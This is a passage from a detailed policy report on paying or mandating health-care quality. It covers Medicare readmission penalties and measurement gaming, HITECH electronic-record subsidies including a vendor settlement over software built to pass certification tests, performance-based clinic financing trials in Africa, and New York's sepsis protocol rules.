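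MedPAC had concluded earlier that observation stays explained only 20 to 25% of the fall in readmissions from 2011 to 2013. It looked at patients who returned for observation lasting a day or more, whereas Sabbatini and colleagues also counted patients whose first stay was under observation. Their result depends heavily on this choice. When they counted observation only as a form of return, target conditions still improved by 0.31 points more than other conditions.

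The gap closed only when Sabbatini and colleagues also counted observation stays as first stays. Among the comparison conditions, observation had grown from 14.1% to 21.3% of all stays, and observation patients return less often than admitted patients, so including more of them lowers the combined rate. This correction is right if hospitals would once have admitted these patients, but misleading if hospitals would have sent them home. The result was nearly identical when the researchers kept only comparison conditions with few observation stays, so it probably does not depend on the assumption that these patients would once have been admitted.

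Other comparisons also suggest that the penalties achieved little. In the same study, readmissions for the target conditions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the scheme than at those facing penalties. Sabbatini and colleagues also cite a similar fall in Canada, which had no such scheme. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* (2021) found that hospitals that depended more on Medicare, and so had more to lose, did not cut readmissions by more than other hospitals. However, these comparisons may understate the penalties' effect, because other insurers may have pressed hospitals to make the same changes, and better discharge routines may have spread to other patients, as new routines may have done in north-west England.

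### Fuller records of patients' illnesses

The expected rate depends on how ill a hospital's patients appear in its records. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are readmitted in each of two years. In the first year the expected number is 20, so the ratio is 1.00. In the second year doctors list more of the same patients' illnesses, which raises the expected number to 22 and lowers the ratio to 0.91, although the patients did no better.

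Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014. According to Medical Xpress' *ACA program to reduce hospital readmissions not all it's cracked up to be* (2017), they attributed 63% of the reported reduction in readmissions to changes in how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals in the scheme and by 20% at hospitals outside it.

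Much of the extra coding has an innocent explanation, because in 2011 CMS raised the number of diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 25. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (2019) found a large jump in recorded severity when the change took effect, especially at larger hospitals. The extra recorded severity improved predictions of who would be readmitted by only about 1%.

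If every hospital codes more fully to the same degree, nobody's penalty changes, because the scheme compares hospitals with each other. But adjusted readmission rates will show a false improvement from one year to the next. Khera and colleagues report that raw readmission rates fell between 2006 and 2014, from 18.9% to 16.0% for heart attacks and from 23.0% to 21.4% for heart failure. Fuller coding cannot explain these falls, because raw rates are not adjusted for illness, but observation stays can affect them. Sabbatini and colleagues used only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, so the reduction they attribute to observation is in addition to the coding effect.

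### Gaming and measurement drift

A hospital that puts a returning patient under observation to avoid a penalty is gaming the measure. Measurement drift happens when records or rules change for other reasons, so the same score no longer means what it used to. Both can make care look better than it is. An auditor may catch gaming, but correcting drift requires changing the measure, for example by counting observation stays.

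Two other Medicare policies were pushing hospitals to keep patients under observation instead of admitting them at the same time. From about 2010, auditors across the country challenged short admissions, and Medicare refused to pay for some of them. The "two-midnight rule" of October 2013 advised hospitals that a stay lasting fewer than two midnights should generally not count as an admission. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the readmission penalties had added to this pressure.

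In their sample of 7.2 million stays, observation rose from 2.15% to 3.95% of stays for the three original conditions, and from 4.16% to 5.83% for comparable conditions outside the scheme. After the penalties began, it grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the target conditions. Hospitals that Medicare had penalised behaved no differently from the rest. Wright and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the audits and to changes in medical practice. They found no turning point when the two-midnight rule began. MedPAC's figures are also evidence against gaming. Between 2011 and 2013, observation stays of at least 24 hours grew by 22.2% among recently discharged patients and by 22.1% among Medicare patients overall.

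Wright and colleagues also argue that gaming would not have been profitable, because reclassifying an admission as observation can cut the hospital's payment by more than 75% and the average penalty was only $217,000. This argument is weaker than their data. The invented hospital above would save $50,000 by avoiding one heart failure readmission and lose about $8,000 by reclassifying a $10,000 stay, so a hospital above the median had a financial reason to cheat. Staff deciding about one patient may not have known that, and the audits gave them a stronger reason to use observation whatever the patient's condition.

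There are some signs of gaming. Wright and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals that had escaped penalties used observation more for heart failure patients who returned just before the 30-day limit than for those who returned just after it. Medical need should not change suddenly at day 30, so this pattern resembles the British blood pressure readings that clustered at the payment target. The motive behind the coding is harder to establish. Andrew Ryan, one of the Michigan researchers, told Medical Xpress that hospitals might have recorded too few illnesses before the scheme rather than too many afterwards.

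Some also suggest that hospitals discourage patients from returning. *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies* (2019) notes that readmissions to a different hospital have risen, and that these patients have longer stays and higher death rates. But the scheme penalises the original hospital wherever the patient is readmitted, so sending patients elsewhere would not avoid the penalty.

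### The dispute over deaths

A hospital can cut readmissions by caring for patients better or by turning away people who need a bed. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for signs that hospitals were turning people away in 8.3 million stays. They divided the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods: two before the law, one between the law and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. The table shows how many percentage points the death rate within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next.

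| Condition | Before the law | After the law | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Assuming the earlier trend would have continued, the death rates for heart failure and pneumonia each rose by an extra 0.22 percentage points after the law. Both also rose faster than expected after the penalties began. In a news story reproduced in NATAP's *CMS Incentivizes Bad Health Care* (2018), one of the researchers, Changyu Shen, said that if the scheme was the cause, it may have led to 10,000 additional deaths over five years.

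The extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, which is what we would expect if hospitals were turning people away. This is plausible because hospitals had up to 10 to 15 times as much money at stake for reducing readmissions as for reducing deaths, according to the study's discussion (reproduced by NATAP). But the same pattern could appear if more patients chose to die at home. Wadhera and colleagues found similar results after excluding hospice patients, though they could not rule out other changes in end-of-life care.

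Deaths after discharge can rise without more patients dying overall, because hospitals may discharge very ill patients sooner. Khera and colleagues found that, before adjustment, pneumonia deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% between 2006 and 2014, while deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. Wadhera and colleagues addressed this by counting all deaths within 45 days of admission. On that measure, deaths did not rise significantly for any of the three conditions after the penalties began, though heart failure deaths had risen significantly after the law passed.

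Khera and colleagues analyzed much the same population with an interrupted time series of monthly death rates and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Deaths after discharge had been rising since 2007 for heart failure and since 2006 for pneumonia, but neither trend steepened significantly when the law passed or when the penalties began.

For heart failure, the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Khera and colleagues estimate that the monthly increase in deaths after discharge went from 0.004 to 0.010 points after the law passed. The interval for that change extends to 0.015 points a month, which would add 0.45 points to the death rate over 30 months, so the study does not rule out harm as large as Wadhera and colleagues report. For pneumonia, the results do conflict, because the same calculation gives at most 0.06 extra points after the law, far below the 0.22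 that Wadhera and colleagues report. The studies adjusted for patients' illnesses in different ways, and changes in how hospitals coded pneumonia over those years could affect the two methods differently.

Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018) studied only heart failure, and found that the adjusted one-year death rate rose from 31.3% to 36.3% after the scheme began. Their 115,245 patients came from 416 hospitals that had volunteered for a registry, and these hospitals may not represent the country. MedPAC points out that when Gupta and colleagues excluded hospice patients, the increase in deaths within 30 days was no longer statistically significant, although a smaller increase over one year remained. MedPAC also saw no clear reason why a penalty for 30-day readmissions would affect deaths over a year more than deaths within 30 days.

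MedPAC's own analysis combined deaths in hospital with deaths in the 30 days afterwards. Adjusted death rates fell for all three conditions between 2010 and 2016, and MedPAC concluded that the scheme had not increased deaths. But this adjustment has the same weakness as the one for readmissions. If hospitals record more illnesses, the model predicts more deaths, and the adjusted rate falls even if just as many patients die. MedPAC believes much of the increase in recorded severity was real, because heart failure admissions per person had fallen by 14% and hospitals were treating milder cases as outpatients.

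Its other evidence avoids part of this problem. Hospitals that cut readmissions more than average also tended to cut deaths more than average, which is reassuring about the hospitals that succeeded. But the relationship is weak. An earlier study that MedPAC cites found a correlation of 0.066 for heart failure. Well-run hospitals might have improved on both counts while others harmed patients without reducing readmissions, so comparing hospitals cannot show whether the national death rate would have been lower without the scheme.

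The penalties may have harmed heart failure patients, but the evidence that they harmed other patients is weaker. Medicare applied the penalties to almost every general hospital at once, so researchers have no good comparison group to settle the question. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* (2024), which reviews the American record, describes a continuing debate about the effect on deaths and notes that some of the early falls in readmissions did not last.

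### The penalties in 2026

Recent research has also questioned whether Medicare penalises the right hospitals. Many patients get their Medicare cover through private plans (Medicare Advantage), and until this year the penalties were based only on the records of patients outside those plans. Where healthier people join the private plans, the remaining patients may be more likely to be readmitted for reasons that the records do not show. Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman (2026) adjusted for this at 3,203 hospitals in *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*. After the adjustment, the fifth of hospitals with the lowest private enrolment would each have paid $30,736 more, and the fifth with the highest would have paid $26,915 less. The adjustment would shift $284 million to $297 million a year between hospitals, more than half of the $521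 million in penalties that Wright and colleagues report for fiscal 2022. Comparing hospitals with similar shares of poor patients did not remove the distortion.

The penalties that took effect on 1 October 2026 are the first to include patients in private plans. They apply to 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 78% the year before (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). Including these patients should make a hospital's score depend less on which patients chose a private plan. It also brings in records from insurers, and Ryan has pointed to a long history of health plans, as well as hospitals, recording patients as sicker when it benefited them.

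## Paying for capacity: US electronic records and African clinics

A bonus paid after the work is done does little for a clinic that lacks a blood pressure cuff. Two large efforts addressed missing equipment more directly. The United States paid hospitals to install electronic records, and several African governments, with World Bank support, gave clinics extra money that was tied to results in some districts and unconditional in others.

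### Paying for electronic records

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered money to hospitals, doctors and other clinicians who adopted electronic records and put them to "meaningful use". They had to use software that an independent body had tested and certified against government criteria. They also had to meet targets for using it, such as ordering medicines electronically for at least 30% of a hospital's patients. Congress set aside $27 billion for these payments.

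Hospitals with at least 10% of their patients on Medicaid could receive a first payment for installing or upgrading an electronic records system, before they met any target for using it. The government added this option because poorer hospitals had trouble raising the money to buy one. By the end of 2012, 18 months after payments began, 52% of hospitals had met the targets and another 24% had received money only for installing or upgrading. Hospitals with the most poor patients were more likely to have received a payment than those with the fewest (82% against 65%), mainly because of the payments for installing or upgrading.

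From 2015 Medicare also penalised hospitals that had not met the requirements. Small and rural hospitals were behind the rest and so more exposed to the penalties, according to AJMC's *EHR adoption in US hospitals progresses but challenges persist*. By then hospitals had received $20.9 billion, or between $4 million and $5 million each. Clinicians received further payments.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, who also led the study of deaths under the Premier scheme, estimated in 2017 how much of the spread of electronic records was due to HITECH. Only short-term acute care hospitals could receive the payments, so they compared 4,268 of these with 851 hospitals that could not. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives the average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records, in percentage points:

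| | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +7.8 |

In 2010, 15% of eligible hospitals had electronic records. Growth of 14.2 points a year for five years brings the share to 86%, close to the 84% of hospitals that had at least a basic system in a government survey for 2015. By this method, growth without HITECH would have been 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4 points a year, and the share would have reached 47%. The Act therefore added about 39 points, or some 1,660 hospitals. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought a system anyway, it spent about $12.5 million for each additional hospital. At 6.4 points a year, hospitals would have reached 86% about six years later than they did.

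This calculation probably makes the delay look too long. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and adoption in acute care hospitals may have been about to speed up in 2010, while the other hospitals had barely started. Adler-Milstein and Jha accept that the two groups had different patients and provided different care, but they had no better comparison because the programme was national. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly, which Adler-Milstein takes as a sign that hospitals had lacked a financial reason to invest.

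Besides the payments, HITECH created the certification system, which gave buyers some assurance about what they were getting, and regional extension centres to support adoption. Adler-Milstein and Jha, quoted in Healthcare Innovation, say they could not separate the effects of these programmes from the effect of the money. They also note that earlier studies found no effect of HITECH on outpatient departments.

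They argue that HITECH succeeded where many bonuses for quality have failed because most hospitals already planned to buy electronic records eventually, and the money made the purchase a higher priority. If so, HITECH is good evidence that a subsidy can speed up a purchase that buyers expect to make, but weaker evidence that a subsidy can persuade them to buy something they don't want.

### What the records did not bring

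By 2015, 96% of general hospitals outside the federal government had certified electronic records software, but Adler-Milstein and Jha wrote that "real challenges remain, particularly in the domains of interoperability and usability", according to Healthcare Dive. Interoperability is the ability of one system to read and use another's data. A hospital can install software on its own, but exchanging records requires cooperation between hospitals and between software companies, some of which compete with each other.

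The study measured the adoption of electronic records and did not examine whether patients did better. When it came out, Jha wrote in a post reproduced by Fierce Healthcare that using the records to improve care was "the hard part". Adler-Milstein thought the spending might not feel worthwhile at the time but would within a decade. The adoption figures cannot confirm this prediction because it concerned improvements still to come.

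### Software built to pass the test

Because payment depended on certified software, vendors had a strong reason to get certified. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* (2017) describes the government's case against eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors. To be certified, software had to be able to look up any drug in a standard set of codes. The government alleged that the company typed the 16 codes used in the certification test directly into its program instead of building the ability to retrieve any code in the set.

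The government also alleged that the software did not accurately log users' actions, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug interactions, and did not let providers transfer patient data to another vendor's system, even though the rules required this. In the government's view, the company had therefore caused doctors and hospitals to make false claims when they claimed payments for using the software. The government also accused the company of paying customers to promote its product.

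The company, three of its founders and three other employees agreed to pay about $155 million in total. The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found them liable. The company also had to hire an independent organisation to review its software quality for five years, give customers free updates and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty.

The alleged trick depended on the company knowing in advance which codes would be tested. If the tester had picked 16 codes at random, even software that could handle 90% of all codes would have passed less than one time in five (0.9¹⁶ is about 0.19). Software that could handle only 16 codes would almost certainly have failed. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit that exposed the problem. The law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and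 share the proceeds, and Delaney received about $30 million.

A flaw in certified software reaches every customer at once, possibly without their knowledge, whereas British doctors could nudge blood pressure readings towards the target one patient at a time. The case covers only one vendor, so we can't tell from it how common such cheating was.

### Paying clinics in Rwanda

In many low-income countries, a central ministry hires the staff and buys the drugs, and local clinics have no budget of their own. Performance-based financing gives a clinic a fee for each service it provides, adjusted for a quality score, and lets it decide how to spend the money, including on staff bonuses. It usually also brings closer supervision and a role for the local community. Donors and governments have put more than $2.5 billion into such projects since the late 2000s, according to *Improving Effective Coverage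 in Health* (2022), a World Bank synthesis by de Walque, Kandpal and colleagues. A clinic in one of these projects may improve because it is rewarded for its services or because it now has money to buy supplies.

Basinga, Gertler and colleagues (2011), in *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment*, tried to separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the extra money. They compared 80 Rwandan clinics that received performance payments with 86 that did not, and raised the budgets of the second group by the average amount the first group earned. Both groups therefore had about the same extra money, but only the first group's depended on performance.

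The fees ranged from $0.09 for a first prenatal visit to $4.59 for a birth at the clinic. Inspectors visited unannounced every three months and gave each clinic a quality score between 0 and 1. The clinic's payment was its total fees multiplied by this score. A clinic with 20 births and a score of 0.80 received 20 × $4.59 × 0.80 = $73 for those births.

After about two years, the share of women giving birth in a clinic had risen by 8.1 percentage points more in the paid group, from a baseline of 35%. Preventive visits also rose by 11.9 points for children under two and 11.1 points for older children. The quality of prenatal care improved slightly. The share of women who made four prenatal visits and the share of children with all their vaccinations did not change.

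Basinga and colleagues think the size of the payments and how much control clinics had over each service explain this pattern. Rwandan women usually began prenatal care in the fifth or sixth month of pregnancy, so to earn $0.37 per woman, a clinic had to find them earlier and persuade them to come more often. Giving a tetanus injection to a woman already in the clinic was much easier. Vaccination was also rising everywhere because of a national campaign.

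The researchers assigned districts to the two groups by coin toss, but the government then redrew the district boundaries and eight districts had to switch groups, which weakened the design. The clinics and families in the two groups still looked similar at the start. Cheating does not seem to have been widespread, since one-off interviews with about 1,000 patients found false reporting in less than 5% of cases. An earlier version of the study, *Paying Primary Health Care Centers for Performance in Rwanda*, concluded that the same amount of money without incentives would not have achieved the same gains.

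### The same comparison in other countries

Later trials gave less support to that conclusion. *Looking into the Performance-Based Financing Black Box* (de Walque, Robyn and colleagues, 2017) compared four groups of clinics in Cameroon. The first got performance payments, closer supervision and freedom to spend the money. The second got the same, but its payments did not depend on results. The third got only the closer supervision, and the fourth got nothing new.

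Vaccination and family planning increased with the full package, but for many outcomes the clinics given unconditional money did about as well. Supervision alone did not improve the health of mothers and children. Neither antenatal visits nor births in clinics rose significantly, perhaps because patients still had to pay fees. Clinics had more staff and supplies, but staff did not carry out more of the recommended steps in a consultation.

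*Decentralized facility financing versus performance-based payments in primary health care* (Khanna, Loevinsohn and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger trial in Nigeria, which randomly assigned 52 districts, with more than 9 million people, to one of two schemes. Clinics in both received operating grants, supervision and control over their spending. The performance scheme paid clinics by results and gave them $2 for every $1 the other clinics received, with the extra dollar going on bonuses. The researchers also surveyed clinics in three neighbouring states, not chosen at random, as a comparison with no new funding.

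A trial in Zambia randomly assigned 30 districts to performance payments, unconditional funds or no extra money. Zeng, Shepard and colleagues (2018), in *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia*, calculated what each approach achieved for its cost. The table shows some results from both trials as percentage-point differences from clinics without extra funding. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

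| | Performance payments | Unconditional funds |
|---|---|---|
| **Nigeria** | | |
| Births in a clinic | +6.7 | −3.1* |
| Children with three doses of the combined vaccine | +11.1 | +20.6 |
| Clinics with basic delivery equipment | +68.8 | +51.8 |
| **Zambia** | | |
| Births in a clinic | +12.8 | +17.5 |
| Postnatal care | +8.2 | +13.2 |
| Use of injectable contraceptives | +19.5 | −2.3* |
| Vaccination against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b | +20.4 | +0.3* |

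In Nigeria, performance payments clearly raised the share of births in clinics more than unconditional funds did, by 10.1 points. They also did more to improve delivery equipment and contraceptive stocks, but did no better on most other measures of care. The clinics on performance payments received twice as much money, so we cannot tell from the trial whether the incentive or the extra money produced the gain in births. But the trial is strong evidence that the incentive added little on those other measures, since the clinics did no better even with double the money. Khanna and colleagues caution that clinics on unconditional funds may have worked especially hard in the hope of joining the bonus scheme.

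In Zambia, districts with performance payments and districts with unconditional funds were meant to receive about the same funding, but spending was much higher in the districts with performance payments. The programme cost $9.21 more per person with performance payments than with no extra funding, and $2.66 more with unconditional funds. Zeng and colleagues estimate that performance payments saved 641 lives and unconditional funds saved 362. Each year of healthy life gained cost $809 with performance payments and $413 with unconditional funds.

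Unconditional funding was cheaper per healthy year, but performance payments bought more health, and the additional health works out at about $1,300 per healthy year. That is below Zambia's 2013 income per person of $1,759 and well below the $2,639 limit that the researchers used to judge good value. A government with a small budget would do better to give unconditional funds to more districts first. One that already funds every clinic could reasonably pay for the additional gains, unless a larger unconditional grant would achieve them for less, which the Zambian trial did not test.

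De Walque and colleagues pooled the data from these three countries with data from Rwanda and Zimbabwe. Except for births in clinics, performance payments achieved no more than unconditional funds, even where the unconditional funds were much smaller. The synthesis is not independent of the trials, because it reuses their data and shares some of their authors. But the World Bank paid for many of these projects, so its researchers had little reason to understate what the incentives achieved.

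Cochrane's *Paying for performance to improve the delivery of healthcare services* (2021) systematically reviewed 59 studies in low- and middle-income countries. Compared with no change, performance payments probably increase the availability of staff, medicines and equipment. Compared with alternatives, mostly similar sums paid without conditions, they may improve quality but may make little or no difference to health. The reviewers rated the certainty of most of this evidence as low. Schemes that adjusted payment for quality and rewarded fair access appeared to increase the use of services most.

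### Knowledge, equipment and effort

De Walque and colleagues also looked at why clinics fell short. A health worker may skip a step in a consultation for lack of knowledge, equipment or effort, and a bonus directly changes only effort. Researchers observed antenatal consultations in five African countries, where staff carried out only about 50 to 60% of the steps that the World Health Organization considers essential. Staff had the knowledge and equipment to do up to a third of the steps they missed.

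*Improving effective health coverage* (LSE, 2022), by the synthesis's lead authors, attributes about two thirds of poor quality to causes other than low effort. If a nurse completes 11 of the 20 steps in the guidelines, that share implies that low effort explains at most 3 of the 9 missing steps, so a bonus that worked perfectly would raise the total to no more than 14. The other 6 steps would need training or supplies.

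A bonus does not reliably improve even the 3 steps. In Cameroon and Nigeria, performance-based financing had its largest effects on equipment and supplies, and little effect on the steps that staff could have done but did not. Where the gap between what staff could do and what they did changed significantly, it widened. This can happen without staff becoming lazier. If a clinic buys its first urine test kits and the nurse rarely uses them, a step that was impossible becomes one the nurse could do but usually skips.

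Training can improve care without a bonus. In Kyrgyzstan, staff who practised on anatomical models and received supervision gave better care to mothers and newborns, even without performance pay. Some evidence from Argentina and Nigeria suggests that performance pay worked mainly by making clear to staff which services mattered. A government might be able to communicate those priorities more cheaply without the payments, because checking results for payment can take up to a third of a scheme's administrative costs.

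Some obstacles to care lie with patients. A comparison of studies found that vouchers and cash for patients raised the use of services by about as much as performance-based financing did, with average gains of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points. Cash paid to families worked better than the other approaches for antenatal visits, which clinics found hard to increase.

### Purchases that last and habits that fade

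Electronic records are a good candidate for a one-off payment because most of the cost and disruption comes at the start, and once staff depend on the system, going back to paper would be disruptive too. Hospitals that met the HITECH target of ordering medicines electronically for 30% of patients typically did so for 92%. Running paper and electronic orders side by side is awkward, so a hospital that had to use the new system for some patients had good reason to use it for nearly all. A yearly foot check for a patient with diabetes, by contrast, takes as much staff time in the tenth year as in the first, and in Scotland such checks dropped sharply once the payments stopped.

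The evidence that electronic records would survive without any incentive is indirect, because some incentives remain. Penalties for hospitals began in 2015, and the use of electronic records still makes up a quarter of a clinician's MIPS score. A subsidy can be worthwhile even if it doesn't permanently raise adoption. If all hospitals would eventually have bought records, HITECH's benefit was the extra years of use, and the value of those years depends on how much the records helped patients.

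A delivery bed or a set of scales may last for years after a single grant, but clinics need regular money for drugs, test kits and contraceptives. In Nigeria, the share of clinics with basic delivery equipment rose from about 17% to 82% with performance payments and to 68% with unconditional funds. Better equipment did not guarantee better consultations. Over the same three years, scores for following the antenatal guidelines fell by 11 points with performance payments and 4 points with unconditional funds, although they fell by 21 points in the comparison states.

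Khanna and colleagues suggest giving every clinic a simple operating grant and adding bonuses only for particular services that depend on what staff do, such as births. That would fit the results in Nigeria and Rwanda better than those in Zambia, where clinic births rose at least as much without bonuses. It is still unclear whether gains of either kind last. The Nigerian researchers took their final measurements while clinics were still receiving the money, and the Zambian surveys began the month after the pilot ended, too soon to show whether clinics stayed stocked without it.

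## New York's sepsis rules and the risks of mandating a protocol

A government can order hospitals to follow a protocol instead of paying them to. New York did this in 2013 for sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own tissues and organs while responding to an infection. According to CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths*, US hospitals treat more than 1.7 million people for sepsis each year, and about 250,000 die. Early treatment probably matters, but doctors often miss sepsis at first because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

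American governments rarely order hospitals to use particular clinical protocols. They usually rely on payment and published results, as Jeremy Kahn, who led the main study of the New York rules, told UPMC (2019).

### The 2013 rules

Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old boy from Queens, died in a New York City hospital in April 2012. Cheney, in *Mandatory Hospital Sepsis Protocols Save Thousands of Lives*, describes his sepsis as undiagnosed and untreated. The state's response took effect on 1 May 2013. Its text, in New York State Department of Health's *Rory's Regulations* (2018), notes that the share of sepsis patients who died ranged from 15% to 37% between hospitals. All 228 general hospitals in the state had to adopt a sepsis protocol that included

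- a way of screening patients for sepsis
- criteria for whom to treat under the protocol and whom to leave out, such as patients who had chosen palliative care
- time limits for giving antibiotics
- goals for restoring blood pressure and circulation, with criteria for using invasive treatment
- separate instructions for children.

Each hospital wrote its own protocol, sent it to the health department by 1 July 2013, and had 45 days after approval to put it into practice. Hospitals also had to train their staff, report how closely they followed the protocol and supply data on deaths, which the state could audit. The state publicly identifies hospitals with more or fewer deaths than expected, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*. The rules added no penalties or funding.

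### Deaths in New York and four other states

*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared 163 New York hospitals with 346 in Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time. It used billing records for about a million adults with sepsis, from January 2011 to September 2015.

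| | New York, before | New York, after | Other states, before | Other states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 30 days | 26.3% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.1% |
| Four or more other illnesses recorded | 58.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| Given a central venous catheter | 37.3% | 35.6% | 48.0% | 43.2% |

The death rate fell by 4.3 percentage points in New York and by 2.9 points in the other states, so a simple difference-in-differences estimate of the rules' effect is 1.4 points. But before 2013, death rates had been falling more slowly in New York than elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues therefore combined the comparison with an interrupted time series, which assumes that New York would have kept improving more slowly without the rules. They found that the death rate in the last quarter of the study was 3.2 points lower than expected (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4). The estimated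 reduction averages 2.2 points across all ten quarters after the rules began.

The size of the effect therefore depends partly on a projected trend, as in the studies of the British QOF. When Kahn and colleagues kept only the states whose earlier trends resembled New York's, the estimates were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, partly because there were fewer patients.

The estimated reduction was already 2.0 points in April to June 2013, before hospitals had to submit their protocols. Some hospitals may have acted early, since several hospital groups were already running their own sepsis programmes. Kahn and colleagues found similar results after excluding the hospitals in one of these programmes. Still, the early reduction suggests that attention to sepsis mattered as well as the protocols, or that part of the difference has another cause.

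Kahn and colleagues doubt that other states would gain as much. New York had a higher sepsis death rate than the other states both before and after the rules, so the rules may mainly have corrected poor care.

The state's own figures suggest a larger benefit. *Decoding Sepsis*, a study of one hospital's protocol, cites data from the state's reporting programme showing that New York's adjusted death rate fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months. That figure has no comparison group, and deaths were falling in other states too. Cheney reports the health department's estimate that the protocols saved more than 16,000 lives between 2015 and 2019. If Kahn and colleagues' final estimate of 3.2 points had held for those five years, with about 18,700 patients a quarter, the total would be about 12,000, and their confidence interval gives a range of about 3,700 to 20,000.

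### Changes in who is diagnosed

A rule that makes doctors look harder for sepsis can lower the death rate among diagnosed patients without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 26 of them die. The next year it has another 100 such patients, and 26 die, but it also screens everyone and finds 20 more patients with mild sepsis, 1 of whom dies. The death rate falls from 26% to 22.5%.

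This is unlikely to explain New York's results, because doctors were diagnosing more sepsis in the comparison states too. The number of sepsis patients per quarter rose by about 21% in New York and about 24% in the other four states. Kahn and colleagues also found no significant link between the rules and hospitals' use of sepsis codes.

Changes in the recording of patients' other illnesses are harder to dismiss. The share of patients with four or more recorded rose by 8.3 percentage points in New York and by only 0.7 in the other states. As with hospital readmissions, fuller records can make the adjusted result look better than it is. Kahn and colleagues think this did not matter much because their adjusted and unadjusted findings were similar.

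The study counted only deaths in hospital, so a hospital could have improved its figures by moving dying patients elsewhere. This is less likely because the share of New York patients who went on to nursing homes and similar facilities barely changed, from 36.6% before the rules to 36.2% after.

### Does faster treatment save lives?

*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used the data that New York hospitals reported under the rules to study the treatment itself. Every protocol had to include three steps within three hours: taking a blood sample to identify the infection, measuring lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and giving broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria. Patients with very low blood pressure or high lactate also had to receive a large volume of fluid within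 six hours.

The study covered 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals. Staff completed the three steps within three hours for 82.5% of them. Each extra hour raised the odds of death by 4%. At that rate, a five-hour delay raises a patient's risk of dying from 20% to about 23%. Seymour and colleagues report a similar 3-point difference between finishing within the first hour and finishing at six hours. Delays in giving antibiotics also raised the odds of death, but delays in completing the fluids did not. Sicker patients tend to get fluids sooner, which could hide a benefit of giving them faster.

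All of these patients were in hospitals covered by the rules, so the study is evidence about the speed of treatment, not about whether the rules worked. It also left out 5,126 patients whose three steps took more than 12 hours.

A more serious problem is that patients who are harder to diagnose may get antibiotics later and also be more likely to die for other reasons. Seymour and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, shock and lactate. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result only if it raised the odds of death by more than 35% and was at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later.

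*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined 590 patients. Doctors were less likely to complete a set of steps similar to New York's for patients who had no fever, were confused, had another acute illness or needed a bedside procedure. Completing the steps was associated with fewer deaths, but the association disappeared after adjustment for these differences. The study is small, so a modest benefit from speed remains possible.

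### SEP-1, the federal measure

In October 2015, the month after Kahn and colleagues' data end, Medicare began requiring hospitals to report a measure called SEP-1. According to CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle*, the measure requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours for all patients with possible sepsis, blood cultures, lactate measurement, rapid fluids, drugs to raise blood pressure if fluids fail, and another check of the patient's fluid needs.

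SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a patient counts as a success only if staff complete every step that applies. If a hospital carries out each of six steps for 95% of patients, and the misses are unrelated, only about 74% of its patients count as successes (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). A patient who never received antibiotics counts the same as one whose doctor forgot to repeat a lactate test.

At first, hospitals' payments depended only on whether they reported their SEP-1 results. In 2023 CMS decided to add SEP-1 to Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, the national bonus scheme. Murphy's *Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Early Management Bundle part of HVBP on Jan. 1* reports that performance from January 2024 affects payments from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. *SEP-1 Update* (2023), by the patient group Sepsis Alliance, called the plan a victory for patients. SEP-1 is one of 14 measures sharing the 2% of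 payments at stake, so only a small part of a hospital's income depends on it.

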